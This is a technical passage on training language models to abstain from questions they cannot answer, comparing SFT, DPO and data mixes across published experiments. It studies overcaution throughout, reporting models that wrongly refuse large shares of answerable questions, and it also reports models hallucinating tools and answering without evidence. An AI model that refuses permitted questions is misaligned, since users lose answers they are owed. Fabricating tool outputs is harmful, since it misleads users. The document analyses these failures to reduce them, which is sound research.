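At the strict threshold, many questions that the model nearly always gets right are labelled unknown. Marking errors add to this, because a question the model gets right all ten times is still labelled unknown if one answer is marked wrong for an unusual spelling. Repeated sampling at this threshold therefore doesn't solve the earlier problem of the model that gives the right year nine times out of ten.

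### One pair of each kind

Cheng and colleagues first used half of the labelled questions for SFT. The target was one of the model's own right answers if the question was known, and a fixed refusal ending in "I am not sure what the answer is" if it was unknown. They then sampled the SFT model's answers to the other half of the questions and built the preference pairs from those. On-policy data like this is useful because the rejected answers are mistakes that the model itself makes.

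Two invented questions show the result, with the refusal shortened:

| Question | Right samples | Label | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which planet is closest to the Sun? | 10 of 10 | known | "Mercury." | "I don't know." |
| What year did the bridge open? | 1 of 10 | unknown | "I don't know." | "1912." |

The same refusal is the rejected answer in the planet pair and the chosen answer in the bridge pair, which should keep the model from simply refusing more. Suppose training made refusals 20 times as likely on every question, say from 2% to 40%, and left the probabilities of "Mercury" and "1912" unchanged. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.554 on the bridge pair but rise to 0.854 on the planet pair, so the average would rise slightly, to 0.704.

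If all the pairs were like the bridge pair, the model could easily reduce the loss by refusing more often everywhere. With equal numbers of both kinds, a uniform change in either direction raises the loss. The loss falls only if the model refuses more on the bridge question than on the planet question, which requires it to tell them apart. If one kind of pair outnumbers the other, a uniform change toward the response that kind prefers can reduce the loss again.

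### Results on TriviaQA and Natural Questions

Cheng and colleagues counted a response as truthful if it was a right answer or a refusal of a question labelled unknown. They also tested the models on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches not used in training. All figures are percentages of the whole test set.

| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: proper refusals | TriviaQA: truthful | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: proper refusals | Natural Questions: truthful |
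|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 37.36 | 29.58 | 66.93 | 19.75 | 41.72 | 61.47 |
| SFT | 28.57 | 46.19 | 74.75 | 15.93 | 53.99 | 69.92 |
| DPO | 39.30 | 38.59 | 77.89 | 20.91 | 45.60 | 66.51 |
| Best of ten | 38.37 | 40.59 | 78.96 | 20.55 | 47.40 | 67.95 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.90 | 40.57 | 76.47 | 23.13 | 42.08 | 65.21 |

"Instruction only" is the original model, prompted to reply "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. The last two rows use a reward model trained on pairs built the same way as the DPO pairs. The best-of-ten method takes ten answers from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

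SFT caused heavy over-refusal. On TriviaQA, the SFT model wrongly refused 19.24% of all questions, which is 43% of the questions it knew. It gave wrong answers to only 6% of all questions, so it was correct on 83% of those it attempted.

Compared with the SFT model, the DPO model recovered 10.7 percentage points of right answers but lost 7.6 points of proper refusals, because it attempted more unknown questions (16.4% of the test set, against 8.8%). A greater tendency to answer could explain both changes. But the DPO model also beat the instruction-only model on both measures, in both test sets. A general shift towards answering or refusing would improve one measure at the expense of the other, so the DPO model must have become better at telling known questions from unknown ones.

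On Natural Questions, DPO scored 66.51% truthful, below SFT's 69.92%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to preference training, which encouraged the model to answer more. The figures support this explanation and also suggest that the training carried over to the new questions quite well. For every 100 known questions, DPO gained about 24 right answers over SFT on TriviaQA and about 20 on Natural Questions. For every 100 unknown questions, it lost about 14 proper refusals on TriviaQA and 11 on Natural Questions. These gains and losses were similar in both sets, but only a quarter of the Natural Questions were known, so the lost refusals outnumbered the added right answers. The truthful rate on such a test also favors caution, since a model that refused every question would score 75.35%.

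In a third test, every question was about an invented entity, so refusing was always right. The instruction alone produced refusals 91.67% of the time, and SFT and DPO both raised this to about 98%. Unfamiliar names seem to be an easy case, and a test can't detect over-refusal without questions whose answers the model knows.

The experiment didn't include a DPO model trained on pairs in only one direction. The recovered answers fit the argument that the planet pairs limit refusals, but the DPO model also had a second stage of training on its own answers, which the SFT model lacked, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

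With data labelled at a threshold of 1.0, DPO alone reached a truthful rate of only 66.14%, slightly below the plain instruction, because the model sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal sentence accurately, which the DPO loss doesn't prevent. Adding the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answers, with a weight of 0.01, raised the rate to 77.89%. At a threshold of 0.5, where the model reproduced the refusal sentence correctly, the same addition lowered the rate from 74.28% to 72.39%. The scoring relied on the wording of the refusal sentence, so a garbled refusal would have counted as a wrong answer, and part of the 12-point gain may come from more accurate wording.

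### Where to set the threshold

Cheng and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0. A higher threshold puts more refusals into the training data. As the threshold rose, the trained model gave fewer right answers and more proper refusals, and its truthful rate increased. They concluded that a higher threshold makes the model more truthful but less helpful.

The first half of that conclusion depends on how the measure treats borderline questions. At a threshold of 1.0, declining a question that the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as a proper refusal and earns the same credit as the right answer, although a user would rather have the answer. The truthful rate can therefore rise while the model becomes less useful on questions it mostly knows.

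*Alignment for Honesty* worked from the other end of the scale. It also drew ten samples for each TriviaQA question, but one right answer out of ten was enough to make a question known. All its training was SFT, on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, and it compared several ways of turning the ten samples into targets:

- The absolute method uses a right answer as the target for a known question and a refusal for an unknown one.
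- The confidence method does the same but puts a statement of confidence before each answer, as a percentage or in words, based on how many of the ten samples were right.
- The multisample method makes ten training examples from each question. Right samples stay as they are, and a refusal replaces each wrong one.

The absolute method discards most of the information from sampling, because a question gets the same kind of target whether one of its ten sampled answers is right or all ten are. The other two methods keep that information. Under the multisample method, for example, a question with seven right samples out of ten produces seven answers and three refusals.

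On TriviaQA, the multisample method had a higher prudence score than the absolute method (67.7% against 47.7%), but it also over-refused more, with an over-conservativeness score of 15.9% against 9.9%. The confidence methods fell in between on both measures. Grading the labels raised the honesty score from 68.9% with the absolute method to about 74% with the confidence methods and 75.9% with the multisample method.

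Another way to avoid a single threshold is to let the user choose it. Cheng and colleagues combined the datasets from all ten thresholds with one that contained only refusals, and started each prompt with a number for how freely the model should answer. Higher numbers marked more loosely labelled data. Changing the number makes the trained model more cautious or bolder without retraining. In the main comparison, the model was 75.91% truthful on TriviaQA and 72.30% on Natural Questions, where it scored highest of the trained models. It was trained without preference pairs and, like the SFT model, gave far fewer right answers than the DPO model.

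### Labels from the wrong model

Building these labels takes a lot of compute, since the model being trained must answer every question ten times. Sharing one dataset across models would avoid repeating this work. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7b-chat with SFT on labels made for two other models of the same size, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat.

| Source of the labels | Right | Proper refusals | Wrongful refusals | Wrong answers | Truthful |
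|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat itself | 28.57% | 46.19% | 19.24% | 6.00% | 74.75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.35% | 50.65% | 27.68% | 3.31% | 69.00% |
| Baichuan2-7B-chat | 8.85% | 53.07% | 36.37% | 1.71% | 61.92% |

Llama-2-7b-chat wrongly refused 43% of the questions it knew when trained on its own labels, 61% when trained on Mistral's, and 81% when trained on Baichuan's. The model trained on Baichuan's labels rarely answered at all, so it rarely gave a wrong answer.

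To refuse the right questions, a model has to tie refusal to an internal signal that varies with what it knows, such as how strongly it favours one answer. Labels based on the model's own knowledge follow that signal, but labels borrowed from another model may not. Suppose Llama reliably knows who wrote a certain novel and Baichuan doesn't. A label borrowed from Baichuan then trains Llama to refuse even though its signal is strong. On some other question, the borrowed label trains it to answer even though the signal is weak. Because confidence now predicts the correct label poorly, the model learns to use whatever else lowers the loss, such as the question's wording or a general tendency to refuse.

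Mismatch probably explains these figures only in part. The Mistral and Baichuan datasets also contained many more questions labelled unknown, and a model trained on more refusals refuses more, even when the labels are its own. A cleaner test would have kept the share of refusals constant. Even so, the model trained on borrowed labels answered a far smaller share of questions correctly than the share labelled known in its training data. Cheng and colleagues took this as a sign that the labels have to be specific to the model.

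Labels from a more knowledgeable model would cause the opposite error. They would mark as known some questions that the weaker model can't answer. Training the weaker model to prefer the correct answers to those questions teaches it to state facts it hasn't learned. The experiment didn't test this case because both of the other models scored lower on its measure of knowledge.

When each model had its own labels, larger models did better. The truthful rate after SFT was 74.75% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 75.35% for the 13-billion one and 80.55% for the 70-billion one. The largest still wrongly refused 10.78% of all questions. It would have refused more if Cheng and colleagues had kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out data, as is common. That version refused many questions it knew the answers to, so they used the final one.

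Labels can also go out of date while a single model trains. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) examined how a model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning on refusal data. The experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the MMLU questions that it already answered most correctly and with most certainty, then retested it on all the questions. Accuracy improved on 69% of those that the model had initially got right less than half the time. Some of this improvement may be chance, because questions selected for low scores tend to score higher when measured again. A higher score also doesn't mean that the model now knows the answer. But when the model has learned the answer, a label fixed before training still trains it to refuse, and the paper identifies this conflict as a significant cause of over-refusal.

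The procedure in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* avoids only part of this problem. The answers in its preference pairs came from the SFT model, but the labels that marked which answer was preferred came from the original model, before any fine-tuning.

### Refusing when a tool is missing

A model that acts through software tools faces a similar choice. If a user asks for the current time in a village and the model has no clock or search tool, the honest response is to say so. Making up a tool and its output is the equivalent of a wrong answer. The correct label depends on whether the prompt lists a suitable tool, so the builder doesn't need to sample the model repeatedly and can use the same label for any model.

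Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, built a test around 296 tools. In one task the prompt lists no tools, and in the other it lists only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another language model judges whether the response makes up a tool or misuses the one available. They ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after reinforcement learning that taught it to reason before calling tools. The training raised the model's reward on its tool-use tasks from 0.22 to 0.45, but it also made the model hallucinate tools almost every time.

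To fix this, they trained the model with DPO on two kinds of preference pairs. When the tool needed was missing, the chosen response stated that it was missing, and the rejected one made up the tool and its output. When the tool was available, the chosen response called it correctly, and the rejected one evasively refused.

| Version of the model | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | Tool-use reward |
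|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| With an instruction to use only listed tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO worked far better than the instruction, but the model still hallucinated more than it had before reinforcement learning, and it became worse at useful work. In both tasks, DPO removed about 62% of the hallucination that reinforcement learning had added. It also removed 48% of the added reward (0.11 of 0.23). This is slightly better than undoing half of the reinforcement learning, which would remove half of each if reward and hallucination moved together.

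Yin and colleagues describe the trade-off as fundamental and the loss of usefulness as unavoidable, but one preference dataset and one 7-billion-parameter model are weak evidence for that. The model's starting point was also extreme. In the same test, the newer Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on made up tools in only 5.4% of cases where none was listed, although it still failed in 56.8% of cases where the listed tool was irrelevant.

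The loss may come partly from the second kind of pair, which sets a correct tool call against a refusal. These pairs teach the model whether to call a tool, but they don't compare good calls with bad ones, and the tool-use reward also depends on making the right calls with the right inputs.

*When2Call* (2025) describes a construction that does. Half of its pairs concern the choice between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, answering directly and saying that the request can't be met. The correct option is the chosen response, and a randomly picked wrong option is the rejected one. In the other half, the chosen response is always a correct tool call, and the rejected response is a damaged copy with a required input missing, a value changed or one of several necessary calls left out. This half is meant to prevent the loss of tool-calling skill that Yin and colleagues observed. The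 two projects used different models and training methods, so comparing their results doesn't show how much of that loss the damaged calls would have prevented.

### Refusing when the evidence is missing

A model in a legal research system should answer only from passages retrieved from a library. If the passages don't contain the answer, it should decline, even if it could make a plausible guess from memory. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), Franzone, Noël and colleagues made preference pairs for this setting from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia.

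Each question appeared with six sets of ten passages. Three sets contained the passage that supports the answer and nine distractors. The other three contained only distractors, none of them on the same topic as the supporting passage. Four open models answered every question with every set, which produced 2,400 responses. Pairing the four responses to each of the 600 combinations of question and set gave six comparisons per combination, or 3,600 in all.

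A language model then labelled the responses, and a fixed rule decided each comparison:

1. If the supporting passage is missing, a refusal beats an attempted answer, and nothing else counts.
2. If the passage is present, an attempted answer beats a refusal.
3. If both responses attempt an answer, the one that the passages support better wins.
4. If they are equal on support, a correct answer beats an incorrect one, and after that a complete answer beats an incomplete one.
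5. If the responses are still equal, the comparison is discarded.

For example, one question is what sentence the accused received. If the passages don't give it, "The provided context is insufficient to answer this question" beats a reply that the sentence was five years. About two thirds of the comparisons ended in ties, which left 1,220 pairs.

| What decided the pair | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Answer over refusal, passage present | 610 |
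| Refusal over answer, passage missing | 347 |
| Better support from the passages | 169 |
| Correctness | 56 |
| Completeness | 38 |

The labels are fairly stable. When Franzone and colleagues had three other language models repeat the labelling, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same preferred response and only 1.2% reversed. The judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a response was a refusal, which determines the label for most pairs. No legal expert checked the labels.

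When the supporting passage is present, the rule puts attempting an answer first, so a wrong or unsupported answer beats a refusal. OpenAI's October 2025 ranking places a refusal above such an answer. The dataset probably contains some pairs in which a bad answer beats a refusal, since nearly a fifth of the attempted answers that had the supporting passage among random distractors were unsupported, incorrect or incomplete in some respect. A builder could avoid these pairs by letting an answer beat a refusal only if the answer is correct and supported.

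Franzone and colleagues used DPO to train several models on these pairs as reward models, then measured how often each model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Ministral-8B, an open model, did so for 59.3% of the test pairs before training and 61.9% after. When they rewrote the short responses in the training pairs to be about as long as the others, the score rose to 81.8%.

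This jump is weak evidence about the effect of pairing refusals with answers, because the rewriting changed what the pairs compared. In the 610 pairs where an answer had been preferred to a short refusal, the rewriting replaced the refusal with an invented answer. Refusals then appeared only as chosen responses. The test pairs went through the same rewriting, so a model that always preferred a refusal would no longer lose points for it.

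A separate benchmark of general questions, which kept its original wording, is more informative because it includes both cases where the passages support an answer and cases where they don't. Franzone and colleagues added 1,600 training pairs from it to the rewritten legal ones. After training on both, Ministral-8B preferred the refusal in 78% of cases where the passages were insufficient, up from 30%. Where the passages did support an answer, its accuracy also rose, from 74.4% to 93.0%. Each figure is based on fewer than 60 pairs and measures how the model scores given responses. The experiment didn't test whether the model would decline at the right moments when writing its own answers.

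## The mix of pairs and over-refusal

When a model can't tell whether it knows the answer to a question, it follows whichever preference is more common in its training pairs, answering or refusing. The ratio between the two kinds of pairs therefore affects how many answerable questions the model refuses.

### How the odds of refusing depend on the mix

If a set of questions includes both known and unknown ones, but nothing in the model's internal state separates them, training can only change how often the model refuses across the whole set. For simplicity, we can treat every attempted answer as the same response. The refusal is preferred in a share $q$ of the pairs, and the answer is preferred in the remaining $1-q$.

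The odds of refusing are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering. Write $o_{\text{ref}}$ for the odds before training and $o_\theta$ for the odds in the model being trained. When a pair prefers the refusal, the ratio $\rho_w/\rho_l$ in the DPO loss equals $o_\theta/o_{\text{ref}}$. When a pair prefers the answer, the ratio is the inverse. With $h = \beta \log(o_\theta/o_{\text{ref}})$, the average loss is

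$$\mathcal{L}(h) = -q \log \sigma(h) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-h).$$

Its slope is $\sigma(h) - q$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(h) = q$, which means $h = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Solving for the new odds gives

$$o_\theta = o_{\text{ref}} \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The exponent makes the result very sensitive to the mix. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the exponent is 10. If 60% of the pairs prefer refusal, the ratio is 1.5, and training multiplies the odds of refusal by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. At 70%, it multiplies them by almost 4,800. The table shows the effect on a model that starts out refusing 5% of the time, with the result of SFT on the same mix for comparison.

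| Share preferring refusal | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.5 | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 40% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 55% | 28% | 7% | 55% |
| 60% | 75% | 11% | 60% |
| 70% | 99.6% | 22% | 70% |

SFT makes the probability of refusing equal to the share of refusals among the targets, whatever it was before training. A balanced dataset therefore leaves the DPO model's refusal probability at 5% but moves the SFT model's to 50%. A system that always outputs its most probable response refuses every question in the set once the probability of refusing passes 50%.

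Real DPO training usually moves a model less than this, for several reasons:

- Most models can separate known from unknown questions to some extent, so the opposing pairs partly act on different questions.
- Training stops after a few passes through the data. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 70% share, the logarithm of the odds has to rise by 8.5, and the push towards refusal weakens as the model approaches that point.
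- A fixed refusal sentence may start well below 5%. From 0.01%, the same 70% share would raise it only to 32%.
- Attempted answers are not all one response. The model can also reduce the loss by making wrong answers less likely and right ones more likely.

The share of refusals in the data therefore doesn't determine the refusal rate after DPO. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) studies refusal in models that take images as well as text. In one test condition, the refusal rate after DPO was 31.1% for InternVL3-8B, 40.4% for InternVL3-2B and 88.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. SFT and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss, produced rates between 83.9% and 94.9% in all three models.

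### Varying the share of refusals in SFT

The effect of the mix is easiest to see in SFT, which has no rejected answers to complicate it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three open models on 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The target was the right answer if the model had answered correctly and "I don't know" if it hadn't. They varied the share of "I don't know" targets from 10% to 90% and measured the share of all test questions each model then declined.

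| Refusals in the training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.6% | 21.8% | 25.9% |
| 30% | 41.2% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| 50% | 56.9% | 56.1% | 80.2% |
| 70% | 74.9% | 68.4% | 89.2% |
| 90% | 93.4% | 87.9% | 96.1% |
| *Wrong answers before training* | *28.8%* | *39.8%* | *46.1%* |

The Llama and Qwen models declined roughly the same share of questions as were declined in their training data. Mistral declined considerably more in the middle of the range.

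These totals imply a lot of over-refusal. Before training, the Llama model got 28.8% of the questions wrong and declined about 2%. After training on half refusals, it declined 56.9%. Even if those refusals included every question it had previously missed or declined, it must also have declined at least 38% of the questions it used to get right. The same calculation gives at least 27% for Qwen and 63% for Mistral.

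Over-refusal was worse on questions from another source. With 20% refusals in the training data, the Llama model declined 33.0% of TriviaQA questions but 78.9% of Natural Questions, although it had originally answered 51.7% of Natural Questions correctly. A share of refusals that looks safe on questions like the training data can cause heavy over-refusal on others.

Adding refusals is also an inefficient way to stop confident errors. Xu and colleagues define a "delusion" as a wrong answer in which the model's confidence is higher than its average confidence in right answers. At a refusal share of 50%, the Llama model declined 72.7% of the questions that had produced delusions and 91.3% of those that had produced less confident errors. It declined over 90% of the delusion questions only when the share rose to 80%, and by then it declined 86.4% of all questions. The model does not clearly distinguish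 questions it gets confidently wrong from those it can answer correctly, so training it to refuse the first kind also makes it refuse many of the second.

The best share of unanswerable examples differs between projects. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a question-answering model for banks, which should decline when the retrieved documents don't contain the answer. Its developers tried shares from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points and chose 22% as the best trade-off between unsupported answers and needless refusals. A builder can also change the effective mix without removing examples by giving refusals a smaller weight in the loss.

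### Four groups of questions

*Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on the mix of preference pairs. It studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds passages for each question and the model reads them before answering. The model can answer from its own memory or from the passages, and should decline only if neither contains the answer.

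The main starting point was a version of Llama-2-7b that other researchers had trained to cope with irrelevant passages. That training had taught it to answer regardless, and it declined none of the test questions. These came from three sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, and each question came with three Wikipedia passages.

Sun and colleagues sorted the questions by two tests. The model knew the answer if all ten of its sampled answers were right without any passages. The passages supported the answer if GPT-4o judged that they contained or directly implied it. In a check on 100 cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time, while simply searching the passages for the answer agreed 76% of the time. The two tests produce four groups, each with its own pairs:

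| Who has the answer | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model and passages | True answer | "I don't know" |
| Model only | True answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer given after reading the passages |
| Passages only | True answer | "I don't know"; a wrong answer given despite the passages; a wrong answer given without them |
| Neither | "I don't know" | A wrong answer given with the passages; a wrong answer given without them; the true answer |

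The last entry is surprising because it ranks "I don't know" above the correct answer, "1907", when neither the model nor the passages contain the year the bridge opened. Sun and colleagues explain that favouring correct answers that lack evidence might encourage speculation.

There is a reasonable case for this. The builder gets "1907" from the answer key, which the model won't have when someone asks about another bridge. Without evidence, the model could give the right year only by stating a guess as fact. If training favoured the true answer here, the model might learn to produce a plausible date whenever it doesn't know the real one.

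The main objection to the labels is that, at this strict threshold, the group includes questions the model nearly always gets right. For those questions, the pair trains the model to withhold a correct answer, which contradicts OpenAI's October 2025 ranking of a right answer above no answer. On questions the model can't answer, the true answer was already very unlikely, so making it less likely has little direct effect on what the model writes. A more cautious builder could label the true answer as rejected only when none of the ten samples was right, and otherwise leave it out of the pairs.

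### Changing the share of refusals

Sun and colleagues trained the model with the DPO loss, the SFT loss on the chosen answers, and a loss that taught it to predict which of the four groups a question belonged to. They then varied the share of training examples from the "neither" group, where refusal is the chosen response.

In the results below, a question is supported if the model's memory or the passages contain the answer. Accuracy counts correct answers to supported questions and refusals of unsupported ones. "Right answers" is the share of supported questions that the model answered correctly. The over-refusal rates are calculated from the other published figures, which imply that about 34% of the 3,000 test questions were unsupported.

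| Refusal share | Accuracy | Right answers | Refusal recall | Refusal precision | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.2% | 73.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 57.5% | 70.9% | 31.9% | 81.2% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 61.6% | 71.3% | 43.0% | 79.1% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 64.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 61.7% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 51.1% | 43.4% | 65.7% | 47.7% | 37% |

With the share raised to 0.5, the model learned to decline 43% of the unsupported questions and lost almost no right answers. Between 0.5 and 0.7, it declined many more of them, but over-refusal more than tripled. Raising the share from 0.7 to 0.9 added almost no proper refusals and lowered the rate of right answers by another 20 percentage points.

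Accuracy peaks at 0.7 partly because of how many test questions were unsupported. At that share, the model refused 22 more of every 100 unsupported questions than it did at 0.5, but correctly answered 7.6 fewer of every 100 supported ones. If fewer than about 26% of the questions had been unsupported, 0.5 would have scored higher. A share of 0.5 would also be better for a developer who thinks a lost right answer matters more than a missed refusal.

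The exact position of the peak is also uncertain because each result comes from one training run, and the amount of data mattered as much as the mix. At a share of 0.7, accuracy was 47.8% with 1,000 pairs, 64.1% with 5,000 and 56.2% with 10,000. Sun and colleagues suggest the 10,000-pair set contained more noise. The steady fall in refusal precision as the share rises is more convincing than any single difference of two or three points.

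The model also differed from the idealised case. At a share of 0.7, it declined 65% of the unsupported questions and 21% of the supported ones. If it had been unable to tell the questions apart, it would have refused all groups at the same rate, so it had learned to distinguish them, though imperfectly.

That distinction carried over only partly to harder questions. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, the model was right 30.4% of the time and had an over-refusal rate of about 43%. A model trained instead on HotpotQA questions was right 52.0% of the time and had an over-refusal rate of about 14%, while still declining 71.5% of the unsupported questions.

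### Removing groups, wrong answers and losses

Sun and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, starting from the version with a refusal share of 0.7.

| Removed | Accuracy | Right answers | Refusal recall | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.1% | 63.7% | 65.0% | 21% |
| Questions that both model and passages can answer | 57.0% | 54.6% | 61.5% | 27% |
| Questions that only the model can answer | 61.7% | 53.4% | 77.7% | 32% |
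| Questions that only the passages can answer | 58.6% | 58.5% | 58.7% | 23% |
| Questions that neither can answer | 48.2% | 73.3% | 0.0% | 0% |
| First type of wrong answer | 61.8% | 68.8% | 48.4% | 10% |
| Second type of wrong answer | 61.5% | 66.2% | 52.4% | 13% |
| Both types of wrong answer | 58.2% | 68.5% | 38.5% | 5% |
| Group-prediction loss | 63.1% | 63.5% | 62.4% | 19% |
| DPO loss | 52.4% | 38.8% | 78.6% | 54% |
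| SFT loss | 37.1% | 54.6% | 3.5% | 1% |

The model never refused when it was trained without questions where refusal was the chosen response. Removing any of the three groups where an answer was the chosen response increased over-refusal. Part of that increase may come from the mix of pairs, since removing answerable questions raises the share of refusals unless the builder adds other answerable questions.

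The mix can't explain everything, because leaving out each group of questions also had a specific effect. When training left out questions answerable only from the model's own knowledge, correct answers on test questions of that kind fell from 68.9% to 47.9%. When it left out questions answerable only from the passages, correct answers on that kind fell from 52.8% to 45.6%, but rose slightly on questions answerable only from the model's knowledge. The model seems to need examples of each situation in which it should answer.

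Labels that ignore one source of knowledge cause similar damage. When Sun and colleagues labelled questions by the passages alone, they trained the model to refuse questions that it could answer from its own knowledge but the passages didn't cover. The share of those questions it answered correctly fell to 43.4%. When they labelled by the model's own knowledge alone, they trained it to refuse questions it could have answered from the passages, and the share of those it answered correctly fell to 23.1%. Over-refusal rose to about 33% in the first experiment and 38% in the second.

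Removing the wrong answers made the model refuse less, and a larger share of its refusals were correct, the opposite of what happened when answerable questions were removed. Much of the model's willingness to refuse, including some of its over-refusal, therefore comes from pairs in which a refusal is preferred to one of the model's own wrong answers. With both types removed, the true answer was the only rejected response left in the "neither" group, and the model still learned to decline 38.5% of unsupported questions. No experiment kept the wrong answers and removed only the true ones, so the value of the disputed choice to use true answers as rejected responses remains unknown.

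Removing either of the two main losses caused a failure, but the two failures were opposite. Without the DPO loss, the model refused more than half of the questions it should have answered. It over-refused as in the SFT experiments, and its overall refusal rate of about 62% was again close to the share of refusals in the data. Training on direct comparisons between answers and refusals evidently helped the model decide when to answer.

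Without the SFT loss, the model almost never refused, and its accuracy fell below the 46.2% it had before training. (The paper's discussion reports this drop as 63.7% to 38.8%, but those figures are for the right answers in the experiment without the DPO loss.) Sun and colleagues observed that DPO mostly made rejected answers less likely without making the chosen ones more likely, which the DPO loss permits. If the refusal sentence starts with almost no probability, the model can learn to rank it above a wrong answer and still never write it.

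### Letting a model's errors set the mix

A builder can also run a model, collect its mistakes and set the mix of pairs by how often each kind occurs, rather than choosing a share in advance. *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to build a dataset called Trust-Align. Its rule was stricter than the one in *Divide-Then-Align*. The model had to answer only from the supplied documents and decline if they lacked the answer, even if it could have answered from memory.

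The construction had four steps:

1. Take about 10,000 questions and combine them with different sets of documents, including sets that look relevant but don't support any part of the reference answer. This gave about 70,000 combinations.
2. Write the chosen response. If the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer, GPT-4 combines the supported claims into an answer, and citations are then matched to them. Otherwise the chosen response is a fixed refusal.
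3. Fine-tune Llama-2-7b on the source datasets, run it on every combination, and keep its faulty responses as candidates for rejection.
4. Rank the faulty responses by severity and keep the worse half, which leaves about 19,000 pairs.

The fine-tuned model produced about 41,000 faulty responses. In 8,786 of them it refused although the documents contained an answer, and these became candidates for pairs that prefer the answer to the refusal. In 13,067 it answered without support, and these became candidates for pairs that prefer the refusal. Before selection by severity, refusal was therefore the preferred response in about 60% of the candidate pairs that set an answer against a refusal.

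This approach is attractive because it produces more pairs against whichever error the model makes more often, refusing too much or answering too much. However, Song and colleagues took all the errors from one Llama-2-7b model and used the resulting pairs to train nine models. A model that makes these errors in different proportions would need a different mix of pairs.

On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need longer answers, the documents supported an answer to 64% of the test questions. The Llama-2-7b model trained with DPO answered 65%, but not always the right ones. The published scores imply that it refused about 23% of the answerable questions and answered about 45% of the unanswerable ones. They also imply that Llama-3-8B, trained on the same pairs, refused more often, turning down about 32% of the answerable questions and answering about 35% of the unanswerable ones. A model's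 overall refusal rate is therefore a poor test for over-refusal, even when it matches the share of unanswerable questions.

The contribution of the pairs against excessive refusal is hard to isolate because Song and colleagues removed them only together with the pairs against unsupported answers. Without either type, the Llama-2-7b model answered 79.1% of the ASQA questions instead of 65.3%. Removing the pairs about inaccurate answers raised the share to 77.7%, and removing those about faulty citations raised it to 77.3%, so the increase may not be specific to pairs that involve refusals.

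Removing all unanswerable questions from the training data gave a much clearer result. Both the Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8B models then answered every ASQA question, whether or not the documents supported an answer. Like the model trained without the "neither" group in *Divide-Then-Align*, they were trained on no examples in which refusing was the better response.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

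Even a well-chosen overall mix can contain local imbalances. The formula for the odds of refusing applies to any group of questions that the model can't tell apart, even a small one. For example, a dataset with equal numbers of answers and refusals might contain a cluster of airport questions in which 70% of the labels favour refusing. The model could then learn to refuse questions about airports, including those it can answer.

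*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* identifies this as a main cause of over-refusal and calls it static conflict. In its example, a model can say which city O'Hare airport serves but not which city Chicago Rockford airport serves. The two questions have similar internal representations, but the training target is "Chicago" for one and "I don't know" for the other. To measure this, the paper takes each question labelled for refusal, finds the most similar question labelled for an answer, and counts how often the similarity exceeds a cut-off. When labels depended only on whether the model was right, the similarity exceeded the cut-off for a significant share of refusal questions.

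The second cause is the one described earlier, in which the model learns an answer during training while the fixed label still tells it to refuse. The paper calls this dynamic conflict. Its method, CRaFT, tries to remove both from SFT data:

1. Measure how often the model answers each question correctly and how consistent its answers are.
2. Train a trial copy on the questions it answers most correctly and consistently, then measure again.
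3. Among the questions with low scores, discard those whose scores didn't fall, since the model may be learning their answers.
4. Keep the most consistent of the known questions and the least consistent of the remaining unknown ones.

All versions used four refusals for every answer, so the comparison tests the choice of questions rather than the ratio of refusals to answers. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are percentages of right and wrong answers, and refusals make up the rest.

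| Training data | MMLU: right | MMLU: wrong | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.8 | 33.1 | 66.8 | 33.2 |
| Labels based on correctness only | 63.9 | 21.6 | 45.4 | 13.2 |
| With the consistency filter | 57.5 | 15.3 | 49.1 | 18.0 |
| With the trial-training filter | 62.1 | 18.4 | 43.0 | 11.2 |
| With both (CRaFT) | 53.3 | 9.6 | 43.5 | 10.9 |

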